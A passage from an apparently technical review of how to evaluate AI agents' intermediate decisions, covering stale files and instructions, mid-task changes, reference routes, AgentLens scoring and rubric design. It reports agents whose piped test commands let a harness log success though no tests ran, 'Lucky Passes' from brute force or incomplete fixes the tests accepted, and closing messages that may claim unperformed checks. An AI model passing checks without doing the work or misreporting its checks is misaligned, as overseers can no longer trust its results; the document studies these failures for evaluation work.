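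2. Copy the folder and edit one file in the copy.
3. Write down which parts of the result should change and which should stay the same.
4. Run the task several times from each folder.
5. Compare the results, and then the logs.

The table shows four useful edits for the travel task.

| Edit | What a careful agent should do |
|---|---|
| Raise Research in budget_v3.xlsx to 210,000 | Report 210,000 |
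| Lower Research in budget_v2.xlsx to 170,000 | Report 200,000, as before |
| Make approval.eml name v2 as the approved version | Switch to the figures in v2 |
| Delete approval.eml | Ask, or warn that the approved version is uncertain |

The agent that relies on version numbers passes the first two tests but fails the third, because it reports the figures in v3 whatever the email says. Repeated runs with the original folder would never reveal this failure.

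*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) likewise recommends deciding beforehand which decisions should stay the same and which may change. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) makes similar edits to biological data, so that the correct answer stays the same, disappears or reverses. It then recalculates the relevant statistic from every edited file to confirm that the edit worked. A test with office files needs a similar check. If Research in v3 rises to 210,000, the total must rise to 490,000, or the agent may react to the incorrect sum.

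A test can also change the date of the question and keep the document the same. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used 50 recommendations that an official body had later withdrawn or replaced. Models saw each old document twice, once with a date on which the recommendation still applied and once with a later date. They changed their answers only modestly. When the text also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B made all 50 of the required changes and Llama-3.1-70B made 47. Both models are old by now, so newer ones may well do better, but the result is a reason to tell agents explicitly which version replaced which, as well as giving them the dates.

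The main difficulty with file-change tests is that agents vary from run to run. Suppose an agent uses v3 in 70% of its runs and v2 in the rest, regardless of the email's contents. Two runs from identical folders will then use different versions with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, so a single changed result proves very little. The evaluator needs to know how often results differ when nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures this baseline when testing individual steps. It restores the situation just before an action, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It also restores the same situation and replays the original action, and counts only the difference between the two success rates as an effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends measuring whether a restored situation matches the original, because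 re-running the same steps doesn't guarantee a match.

Edits can also leave clues that no real folder would contain. During the development of *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a file name stored in a compressed file's header revealed a swap to one agent. The fix was to pass every file, including the unedited originals, through the same program. In Context2Agent Bench, a builder inspected timestamps down to the nanosecond to find pages that a script had edited. Devanathan and colleagues set all the modification times in their largest collection to a common pattern at each update. This removes the timestamp clue to the edits, but people also use modification times to judge versions, so the test can't show whether an agent gives them too much weight.

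*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) uses a controlled comparison to test whether an agent checks that a note is still current before relying on it. The agent inherits six one-line notes, each linked to a source record, and may look up two of the records before making a business decision. One note warns against repeating a discount. In one version of the archive the warning still stands, and in the other a later record has withdrawn it. The agent sees the same text in both versions until it chooses which records to look up. Nakayashiki scores whether the decision fits the current record, and separately logs whether the agent chose to look up that record.

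Across six models, agents followed the withdrawn warning in 116 of 150 episodes. They looked up the relevant record in only 32 episodes, and in all 32 they decided in line with it. In the other 118, they made the correct decision only twice. When the experiment replaced one of the agent's chosen records with the relevant one, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The same substitution changed almost nothing in episodes where the warning still stood. The models evidently had little trouble using a correction once they saw it, but they usually didn't look it up. The tight limit on lookups was a major reason. In a related experiment, agents chose the relevant record 17.0% of the time with two lookups and 88.7% with four.

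### Outdated lines in instruction files

Mehtiyev and colleagues applied the file-change design to instructions that had gone out of date in real software projects. They searched public repositories for lines that had once been correct, that a later move of the code had made wrong, and that had survived subsequent edits of the same file. Three lines met all their requirements:

- a test command in pyflow, a program-analysis tool, that names a folder the tests have since left
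- a code location in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, that names a file whose contents have moved
- a procedure in aghub, a project written in Rust, that tells the reader to add new code to a folder that no longer exists

They wrote 22 bug-fixing tasks for these projects and ran each one with the line left stale, with it corrected to the current location, and with it removed. The code and the bug report stayed the same. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every version of each task five to seven times in Claude Code, for 732 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent ran, read or wrote something at the old location.

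| Instruction | Tasks | Stale line | Corrected line | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 8 | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 8 | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 6 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in at least 77 of 80 runs under every version of the test command and the procedure, and in all 252 runs of the code-location case. In four of the test-command tasks, Sonnet produced the same patch, byte for byte, in all 15 of its runs, so no test of the finished code could have distinguished those runs.

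The logs could show a difference between runs with the stale test command and runs with the corrected one. The stale command in the documentation pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it found no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had shortened the output by passing it through a second command, which succeeded, so the harness recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix ran no tests, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. A process criterion such as "The agent ran the tests after its fix" would have passed those 19 runs unless the grader also looked at the output.

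The code-location line had no effect because none of its tasks needed the file it named. The bugs were nearby, and the agents reached the faulty file within two calls. The procedure's effect depended heavily on the task. When the bug report gave only the general area of the problem, the agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though Sonnet's report also named the correct module.

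The stale line had a small and mostly undetectable effect on effort. On the test command, Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because it is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Sonnet also used more tokens (the units of text that models process), but not significantly more. Haiku used slightly fewer calls with the stale command, but its runs varied too much to support a conclusion. For the procedure and the code location, they detected no overall difference in calls or tokens for either model. Each case had only a few tasks, so this doesn't rule out some extra effort.

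In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent went to an old location, it later reached the current location or ran the real tests, usually after searching the repository. Only 21 of the final reports mentioned the outdated line, and none suggested correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, although the task had not asked for that.

The detours would have been hard to trace to their cause from the logs alone. Claude Code loads the instruction file automatically, so there is no call to open it, and the agents cited the file before their first visit to the old location in only 2 of the 133 runs. Visiting the old location also doesn't prove that an agent followed the stale procedure, because agents still went there in 20 of 80 runs with the procedure removed, apparently guessing the location from the way the code was organised. The stale procedure raised use of the old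 folder by 69 percentage points compared with the corrected procedure, but by only 44 compared with no procedure.

The detection script was also flawed because it missed some old paths after an agent changed folders. Fixing it changed the coding of 19 Sonnet runs in the procedure case. The study covered only three lines from three projects, with small artificial bugs and two models from one company, so it can't show how often stale instructions cause trouble in ordinary work.

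Counting all 78 uses of the old test command as failures would also be harsh, because the command came from the project's instructions and the agents had no reason to doubt it before they ran it. The clearer error was accepting a test run that had tested nothing.

### Old copies in a searchable collection

When an agent relies on search, the search tool often partly determines which version the agent uses. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) propose that agents should be able to use only approved, current documents. To test this, they wrote outdated copies of six documents in a small artificial collection. Each copy contradicted the current document on five facts, which gave 30 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them under three retrieval conditions, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers against the current facts.

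| How the model got its documents | Questions passed | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ContextNest's selection by tags, current documents only | 29 of 30 | 215 |
| Keyword search, including the outdated copies | 28 of 30 | 655 |
| Keyword search, current documents only | 27 of 30 | 725 |

Sulpovar and colleagues present this as a win for their system, which the first author's company maintains. But the comparison between the two keyword searches isolates the effect of the outdated copies, and the search that included them scored one question higher. That search failed on two questions. On one, about the format of error messages, the model gave the outdated answer. On the other, about what counts as a top-severity incident, the search found no relevant document, and the model correctly replied that it lacked the information. So the outdated copies produced just one wrong answer in 30,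 even though every question asked about a fact on which the versions disagreed.

The three failures that occurred without the outdated copies must have had other causes. ContextNest's advantage on the incident question came from a query for documents tagged "runbook" and "incident", which was certain to return the right one. This advantage owes more to good tags and a well-chosen query than to version control. The reduction in tokens looks more reliable than the difference in accuracy, which depends on one or two questions. Sulpovar and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the pass rates.

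StaleBench gives better evidence that old versions do harm when they appear alongside the current one. Murshed compared two ways of storing facts that returned the same top result for all 468 test questions and differed only in the results below it. The two models that read the results were 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points less accurate when the lower results included outdated statements and no dates were shown. An evaluator who checked only whether the top result was current would have rated the two methods as equal. The advice to let agents read old drafts without penalty still holds, but the drafts should at least have clear dates or labels.

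Devanathan and colleagues measure "rule precision", the share of the rule versions in a support agent's files that are still active. In their simulated airline, agents whose files contained every rule a ticket needed resolved about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three when the files also contained six or more stale versions. Rules that change often may govern harder tickets, which could account for some of that drop. A few stale versions did little harm on one hotel-refund ticket, where agents with three or four of them succeeded in all 14 attempts. Devanathan and colleagues note that having an old rule in an agent's files doesn't prove that the rule drove a decision.

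Comparing new rules with rules that had replaced an earlier version showed a clearer pattern. Agents that searched the raw documents passed 11 to 13 percentage points fewer tickets on the changed rules than on the new ones. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for agents whose builders had condensed the documents into notes or something similar and updated these at each stage, probably because the updates had overwritten the old rules.

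### When the information changes during the task

An agent can read the right version of a file and still act on a stale one if somebody updates the file before the agent finishes. In the travel case, a second email withdrawing v3 and approving a new budget might arrive while the agent is writing.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) creates this situation in two simulated office applications. The application first shows the agent a value, then changes the underlying record once, at a later request, without announcing it. The agent may or may not look at the record again before it books the appointment or approves the payment. The change has to come after the agent has seen the old value, because otherwise nothing the agent knew would be out of date.

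In the insurance task, the correct payment is

approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit)

where the deductible is the part the customer pays. Suppose a customer claims 900 with a deductible of 100, and the limit falls from 1,000 to 600 after the agent has read it. An agent that relies on the old limit approves 800, but the correct amount is 600. Either way the agent has approved the claim, and a test that asked only whether it had done so would pass both. EnvOS compares the payment with the limit in force at the moment of approval, so the agent that paid 800 fails. The numbers have to suit the test, though. If the limit had fallen only to 850, both agents would have approved 800 and the stale limit would have gone unnoticed.

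EnvOS logs whether the agent went back to the source but does not score this. An agent can succeed without going back if the current value appears on its screen, and an agent that goes back can still get the arithmetic wrong. The score therefore shows whether the action fitted the facts at that moment, and the log helps explain how the agent arrived at that action.

In some runs the application displayed extra information just before the final step. The table gives the number of tasks completed correctly.

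| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the record | Current information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

At the clinic, the location of a session changed during the task. Showing Opus the new location worked much better than reminding it to check, and the difference remained significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all their tests. Only one of the 16 runs with a reminder followed the link. The limit of 48 actions per task may be part of the reason, since an extra visit would use some of them up. Sonnet's gain on the insurance claims was significant in the planned test but not after the wider correction,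 and Gemini's was not significant.

Without extra help, Opus failed every clinic booking but completed every insurance claim. According to the logs, it succeeded on the claims because it requested the policy again after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet did so in only one. Opus may have done this because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, whereas the clinic instructions had no comparable wording. This is a guess, since the two tasks also differ in other ways.

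The experiment has only a few control runs without a relevant change, so it can't measure how much harm the change itself did. It also can't measure run-to-run variation, because each model attempted each task once per condition.

Whether the clinic failures were bad work is debatable. The agent had seen the location shortly before, nobody announced the change, and a human receptionist might have made the same booking. The booking was still wrong, so it should fail an outcome check. But not rechecking the location should count as a process failure only if the task or the organisation's rules called for a recheck.

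## Comparing an agent's steps with known good routes

Scores for files and versions leave out the order of the steps and anything the agent did besides reading. To cover the whole run, an evaluator can record one good run as a reference and compare later runs with it. For the travel budget, the reference might have five steps:

1. List the folder.
2. Open approval.eml.
3. Open budget_v3.xlsx.
4. Open travel_policy.docx.
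5. Write summary.docx.

Suppose another agent opens budget_v3.xlsx first, then reads the email to confirm that v3 is the approved version, and otherwise follows the same steps. This agent is just as careful, so its run should pass a sound comparison.

### From exact matching to milestones

ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, defines three rules for comparing tool calls:

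- **Exact:** the run contains the same calls as the reference, in the same order, and no others.
- **In order:** the run contains all the reference calls in the same order, but may contain others in between.
- **Any order:** the run contains all the reference calls, in whatever order, and may contain others.

The careful agent read two documents in a different order, so it passes only the third rule. Exact matching, the default in ADK, also compares the arguments of each call. If the call that writes summary.docx includes the text of the summary, a differently worded summary counts as a mismatch.

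The documentation for LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, suggests strict matching for cases like looking up a policy before authorizing something, and unordered matching for retrieval where order doesn't matter. *EnvFactory* (2026) likewise notes that equally valid runs can make independent read-only calls in different orders. Opening the email and opening the budget are such calls.

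Looser rules make the opposite mistake more often, as the table shows. The last column is for a fourth method, milestones with forbidden events.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads v3 before the approval | Rejects wrongly | Rejects wrongly | Accepts | Accepts |
| Follows the reference, but also compares v2 | Rejects wrongly | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
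| Follows the reference, but also opens v2 and copies its figures | Rejects | Accepts wrongly | Accepts wrongly | Rejects |
| Follows the reference, but skips the policy | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) introduced this fourth method for phone-assistant tasks. A milestone is an event that must happen during the run, and a "minefield" is one that must not. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The four milestones are switching on the service, searching the contacts correctly, calling the messaging tool correctly, and having the right message in the database. The agent can complete the first two in either order, but both must come before the successful call to send.

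The scoring program matches milestones to moments in the run as closely as it can while keeping the required order. Each match gets a similarity from 0 to 1, and the score is the average. If the run hits a minefield, the score drops to 0. Efficiency doesn't affect the score, so an agent that tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again can still get a full score.

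For the travel budget, there could be four milestones: the approved figures, the approval and the rule on contractor travel each reach the model, and the finished summary gives Sales as 280,000 and Research as 200,000. Changing any of the five original files could be a forbidden event. An agent that missed only the contractor travel rule would score 0.75, and one that also overwrote budget_v3.xlsx would score 0.

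An agent can avoid forbidden events by doing very little. Lu and colleagues included tasks that were impossible with the tools provided, and counted as forbidden the calls an agent would make if it invented the missing information. Mistral-7B scored 76.8 on these tasks and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although their averages over all tasks were 29.8 and 73.0. The weaker model did well because it often failed to call any tools. An evaluation that uses forbidden events therefore also needs milestones, and preferably some tasks where acting is the right choice.

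Milestones also take a lot of work to write. Two experts wrote the 1,032 scenarios, and Lu and colleagues report that the intermediate milestones in particular required detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions.

### The case against grading the route

Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations warns against checking for a set sequence of tool calls. It calls this "too rigid" and the resulting tests "overly brittle", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. The guide says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

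Unfair rejections may well increase as models improve, because a more capable agent has more ways to do the task and so more chances to depart from the reference route. That route shows how its designer, or an older model, would have done the task, and a team that tuned its agent to raise the score would be teaching it to imitate the reference. *DynSTEER* (2026) similarly says that comparison with a single path penalizes legitimate exploration.

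Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice for coding agents in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They accept a strict check when a task is simple and has one best solution. For more complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path, they advise developers to "avoid enforcing a rigid tool sequence" and suggest having a judge model decide whether the steps solved the problem safely. Google's own kit, however, uses exact matching by default.

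Both sources include some checks on steps. One of Anthropic's sample configurations, for a security fix, requires the agent to read the authentication code, edit a file and run the tests. Another, for a refund, requires it to verify the customer's identity. Anthropic presents these as examples of what graders can do, and says that most coding evaluations need only tests and a rubric for code quality. Mullen and Gunderman go further and recommend a suite of small tests for single actions. Their worked example asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and fails it if it answers from memory instead of searching the web. This checks which source the agent used, much like checking that the travel agent read the approval.

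Outcome checks can also be brittle and reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test because it used a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer. On another benchmark, a grader that expected 96.124991… rejected 96.12. The best protection for both kinds of check is to read the logs of failed runs, as the guide advises, to see whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

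### Requiring facts and leaving the order free

The objection holds for sequences, but it is much weaker against a short list of facts that the agent must establish on any valid route. The earlier table of what the travel agent needs is such a list. It allows for alternative sources, and the agent can establish the facts in any order.

Often a grader doesn't need to check the order of an agent's steps, because the task itself determines it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) draws an arrow from one action to another if the second needs a value that the first produces, such as a customer number. An agent can't carry out the second action properly without the first, so the grader checks only that the critical actions took place and ignores their order and any repeated calls.

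A separate rule about order is necessary when the software allows the wrong order and checking later would be too late. For example, an eligibility check is of little use after the refund has gone out. But an agent can still change a file after writing it, so it could draft summary.docx, read the policy, and then correct the draft or leave it alone. The criterion from earlier examples, "The agent opened approval.eml before it wrote the summary", is therefore a little too strict. It would be better to require the agent to read the email before it finishes, or before it sends the summary to anyone.

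Evaluators who score order should watch for double counting. In *SIGIL* (2026), an agent that breaks an ordering rule fails every requirement attached to that rule. If the rule is attached to both "check eligibility" and "issue the refund", the agent fails two requirements for one mistake. It would fail only one if the evaluator made the order a separate requirement.

A looser alternative is to show a judge model the reference route as an example. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) tells its judge that the reference is one possible solution, and that it should accept other valid tools and orders but penalize missing required steps. However, the judge then has to work out which steps were required, which the evaluator could have specified in advance.

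Software can also try to find the required steps by comparing several good runs. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) merge two to ten passing runs into one graph. They treat the states that every path to the end goes through as essential and the rest as optional. For example, if a loading screen appears in only some of the runs, a new run can skip it. They built a reference from three passing runs of an agent using a code editor and tested it on 25 more. It separated all 14 failing runs from the 11 passing ones, but the test was small and used one artificial bug.

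With the travel budget, this method would share a weakness with removing files one at a time, because a single passing run that skipped the policy would make the policy optional. Differences in reading order could also make needed files count as optional. Suppose one run reads the approval and then v3, another reads v3 and then the approval, and both continue to the policy. If the software merges each file into a single point on the graph, the graph contains a path from the folder listing to v3 to the policy. Neither agent took that path, but the approval no longer counts as essential because the path skips it. v3 doesn't count as essential either, because another path goes from the folder listing to the approval to the policy. Merged runs are safer as a way to find steps that the evaluator overlooked.

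### Merging several good runs into one reference

*AgentLens*, which Microsoft researchers and a collaborator published in May 2026, adapts this merging to coding agents and turns the comparison into a score out of 100. The runs come from eight models using the OpenHands harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs where each project's own tests check whether the bug is fixed. The study included only tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed.

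The method first labels each action by its purpose, as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The same tool can get different labels depending on what the agent did before. For example, reading a file at the start of a run is exploration, but reading a file the agent has just edited is verification. Fixed rules assign the labels, and they matched the consensus of seven annotators on 93.8% of the actions for which the annotators reached a consensus.

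Next, it merges five passing runs of the same task into a tree, always leaving out the run it is about to score. Runs that begin alike share a trunk and split into branches where they diverge. Small differences don't cause a split, so two agents that read overlapping parts of the same file count as having taken the same step. The tree for a travel-budget task might start with the folder listing, then split into one branch where the agent reads the approval first and another where it reads v3 first. An agent could follow either branch without losing marks. But if all five runs read the approval first, the tree would have only that branch.

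Finally, it compares the new run with the tree using four signals:

- **Structural alignment (20%):** how closely the agent's steps match the best-fitting branch, with some attention to their order.
- **Set coverage (15%):** the share of all the steps in the tree that the agent took, in any order.
- **Coherence (30%):** how steadily the agent moved from exploring to editing to checking, with deductions for going back and for blind retries.
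- **Temporal profile (35%):** how closely the mix of purposes in the early, middle and late thirds of the run resembles the mix in the tree.

The coherence formula, slightly simplified, is

coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − retries ÷ all moves)

A run of 12 moves, with 6 forward, 2 back and 4 blind retries, scores 6/8 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5. A run that explores, edits and checks without going back scores 1.

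Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) are "Ideal", with a score of 70 or more; 785 (69.1%) are "Solid", with a score of at least 47 but below 70; and 122 (10.7%) are "Lucky Passes", with a score below 47. The table shows the results by model, with the average quality score of each model's passing runs.

| Model | Lucky share of passes | Quality of passing runs (rank) | Pass rate (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
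| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 66.2 (2nd) | 87.9% (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 67.4 (1st) | 86.8% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 56.7 (6th) | 77.3% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 56.1 (7th) | 64.6% (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 54.7 (8th) | 59.9% (5th) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 58.3 (5th) | 45.9% (6th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 59.2 (4th) | 42.9% (7th) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 63.4 (3rd) | 34.9% (8th) |

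Every model ranks differently by quality than by pass rate, though three move only one place. GPT-4o moves the furthest, from last by pass rate to third by quality. These models are no longer current, but the table still shows that agents with similar pass rates can work very differently.

### What the "Lucky" label measures

*AgentLens* assigns its labels, including Lucky, with a second score instead of the one built from the four signals. This score gives 25% each to coherence and to coverage of the best-fitting branch, 10% to structural alignment, and a total of 30% to two measures of whether the agent went through the same stages as the reference. The last 10% is a bonus for passing the tests. The second score leaves out the temporal profile, which has the largest weight in the first.

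The cut-off of 47 comes from a separate pilot set of 278 runs, where a value of 46.4 on the first score best separated passes from failures. The paper rounds this up and uses it to identify Lucky Passes on the second score, which includes 10 bonus points for every passing run. Most passing runs score between 50 and 75, so a slightly higher cut-off would label many more of them Lucky Passes. None of the paper's robustness checks varies the cut-off, so the 10.7% shouldn't be read as a natural rate of luck.

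The weights of the four-signal score also come from the pilot set, where a search chose the combination that best distinguished passing runs from failing ones. On the main set, a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that orderly work is correlated with success. But a score tuned this way mostly measures how much a run resembles other successful runs, so a passing run with a low score may be careless or just unusual.

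Some Lucky Passes are clearly of the unusual kind. The paper sorts the 122 into five groups:

| Group | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent retried or went in circles until something worked |
| Incomplete | 41 | It made a partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | It made a quick fix and never checked it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | It solved the problem in a legitimately different way |
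| Excessive exploration | 5 | It kept searching long after it could have stopped |

In one of the 15 divergent runs, GPT-5.2-Codex found the right file, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, fixed the code and confirmed the fix. It scored 37 because it had covered only 11% of the reference. Merging five runs reduced this unfairness, which Anthropic warns about, but did not remove it. The paper acknowledges the problem and calculates that leaving out the divergent runs lowers the Lucky share to 9.4%.

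A different problem affects one task, from the Python library requests, that accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. Two of these runs passed without any edit to the library's source. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and in the other, GPT-4.1 searched and read for 34 steps without editing anything. If the logs are complete, the tests probably passed without a fix, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

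"Lucky" also implies that the agent would often fail if it tried again, which the paper doesn't establish. Only 57 of the 122 runs contained no verification, and an agent that makes a correct fix without testing it may be skilled but overconfident. Across models, a high Lucky share isn't associated with a low pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 passes more than twice as often as GPT-4o and has more than four times its Lucky share. The dataset has about five runs per model and task, so someone could check whether a model with a Lucky Pass on a task fails its other attempts at that task more often. The paper leaves for future work a related test of whether training on high-quality passes produces better agents than training on randomly chosen passes.

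The references come from runs that merely passed, so they can contain the same bad habits. In 30 of the 47 tasks, the runs available for the tree included at least one Lucky Pass. When the researchers rebuilt the trees without Lucky Passes, the Lucky share rose from 8.3% to 9.2% and the ranking of models stayed the same. The starting figure was 8.3% because these checks used a new random selection of reference runs and excluded the scored model's own runs. That change alone lowered the headline figure by more than two points, more than any of the other checks did, so the size of the Lucky share depends a good deal on the choice of reference runs.

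The ranking is more robust. It was identical on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, so GPT-4o's third place isn't just due to solving easier tasks. Excluding a model's own runs from its references lowered the scores of seven models but mostly preserved the order. When failed runs were also counted, GPT-4o came fourth, or third without the bonus for passing. Changing the rules for when two steps count as the same had almost no effect. In the pilot data, removing any one of the four signals made the first score worse at separating passes from failures, while small changes to the weights made little difference. These checks give more support to the claim that models differ in how tidily they work than to any individual label.

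Even a perfect measure of tidiness would be a poor test of file choice. Suppose the travel tree has a single branch with six steps: the five in the reference and a last look at the finished summary. An agent follows it exactly, except that it opens budget_v2.xlsx instead of v3 and copies the stale figures. It matches five of the six steps and does everything in a sensible order, so if the outcome check looks only at the total, it gets about 94 on either score, well inside the Ideal range. A careful agent that read v3 before the approval would get 98 or 99, so using the wrong budget lowers the score by only four or five points more than a harmless change of order.

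### How far a run gets before an action fails

An evaluation can also avoid penalizing valid alternatives by not using a reference route. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) count how many actions an agent completes before the first one that is not executable. An action is executable if the tool exists, its arguments are valid, any value it refers to is available and the current state allows it. A program checks the actions in order against the benchmark's own rules. The agent can take any route, provided each action passes these checks.

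In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to delete a contact. It first passes the phone number instead of the internal identifier, and the tool rejects the call. It then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The final state is correct, but the agent made its first error at step one. An agent that looked up the identifier first would have made no errors.

From the position of the first error, Rezaeian and colleagues calculate several measures:

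- the share of runs in which every action was executable
- a survival curve, which gives for each number k the share of runs that reached k actions without an error
- the average fraction of a run completed before its first error
- the recovery rate, which is the share of runs with an error that still succeeded

The survival curve falls when a run ends as well as when an action fails, so a drop does not always indicate failure. For example, an agent that finishes the job in three actions counts as not having reached the fourth.

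The study tested three models on 564 tasks, using four ways of organising the agent. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests sequences of tool calls.

| How the agent worked | Runs with no failed action | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 69% | 61% |
| Wrote a plan but was free to depart from it | 78% | 78% |
| Followed an unchecked plan | 47% | 94% |
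| Followed a plan that a second model had checked | 94% | 94% |

The last two agents tie on final success, but one of them had a failed action in more than half of its runs. The difference was even greater with the older Llama-4 Maverick. When it followed an unchecked plan, 148 of its 200 runs succeeded, but 138 of those succeeded only after a failed action.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a failed action does. A rejected attempt to delete a contact does none, but a failed call in a payment workflow might waste money or require a person to step in. The agents with unchecked plans recovered from 73% to 90% of their errors on this benchmark, while the others almost never recovered from theirs. Given the size of that gap, the unchecked plans probably led to different kinds of errors, many of them easy to repair. The benefit of checking plans didn't carry over to customer-service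 tasks, where GPT-5.4 completed 93% of its runs without a failed action whether or not a second model had checked the plan.

Prefix executability gives the exact position of the first error and separates clean successes from recoveries. A final score or a set of milestones does neither. It also needs no reference run or judge. But Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run can still be wrong. If a travel agent copies figures from the wrong file, budget_v2.xlsx, the measure records no error because the file exists and opens normally. It also records a failure at the first step for an agent that guesses the name budget_approved.xlsx, gets an error, lists the folder and then does everything right.

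The measure is more useful when an outdated source makes an action fail, as with the obsolete test command that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied. The checker still needs the real result of each action, because the harness in that study logged the failed test runs as successes.

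## Writing and combining criteria for intermediate decisions

Comparing an agent's run with a good route can fail to reveal that the agent used the wrong file, so an evaluator who cares about file choice has to write a criterion for it. The criterion "The agent used the right sources" is too vague to grade, because "used" can mean anything from opening a file to taking figures from it. Graders might also disagree about whether the travel policy counts as a source.

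### Five criteria for the travel budget

The vague demand can be split into five narrower ones, each with the evidence that would settle it.

| Criterion | Evidence for a "yes" | Grader | "Cannot tell" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department figures in the summary come from budget_v3.xlsx | The figures match v3, and those lines of v3 reached the model or a script that copied them | Code | The harness saved neither the tool results nor the script |
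| The agent confirmed that v3 is the approved version before it finished | The sentence in approval.eml that names v3 reached the model | Code | The log shows a call to open the email but not what came back |
| The agent saw the rule on contractor travel before it finished | The sentence in travel_policy.docx that excludes it reached the model | Code | The log has only the first part of a long tool result |
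| The closing message claims no check that the agent skipped | Each claimed check matches an event in the log | Judge | A claim refers to a program whose output the harness didn't save |
| Any source outside the agreed list has the same authority as a listed one | The document's origin and approval | Person | Nobody can establish who issued it |

A grader also needs evidence to answer "no". If the log contains every tool result in full and the sentence from approval.eml isn't there, the answer to the second criterion is "no". If the sentence is missing but the log has gaps, the answer is "cannot tell". The fifth criterion also needs a "not applicable" verdict for runs in which the agent used only listed sources. This differs from "cannot tell" because nothing is missing from the record.

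The second and third criteria check only whether the agent had the information, because proving that it acted on the email would require another run with the email changed.

Code should handle any check that only requires matching, such as whether a sentence appears in a tool result or a number appears in a table. A judge model is better at checks that depend on meaning, such as whether "I reviewed the relevant documents" claims that the agent read the policy. A person should decide questions of authority, review the criteria before anyone uses them, and settle disputed verdicts.

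*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for 200 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions with an agent. Code runs 1,257 checks, 93% of which test whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. A judge model scores 2,308 quality criteria on a scale from 0 to 4. Language models drafted both sets, people reviewed them, and the judge's rubric stayed the same for every agent. Both sets apply to delivered files. Code can do a larger share of the checking for file use, because most of the evidence is in the log and has a predictable form.

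### Wording that graders can agree on

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) compared two rubrics on the same set of runs, in which agents turned designs from Figma, a design tool, into working web pages. Three judge models scored the record of each run from 1 to 5.

A language model wrote the first rubric. Its eight criteria covered narrow topics, such as extracting icons, but their score levels were generic, running from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Experts wrote the second rubric, which had one criterion for each of the work's four phases: inspecting the design, collecting its colours and fonts, building the components and testing the result. The boundaries between its score levels were events that a grader could look for in the record, such as the agent creating a file of colours and fonts before writing any components.

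Mean agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on 92 runs. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the gain came from Gemini, whose agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.65 with Claude and from 0.31 to 0.52 with GPT. Agreement between Claude and GPT barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64.

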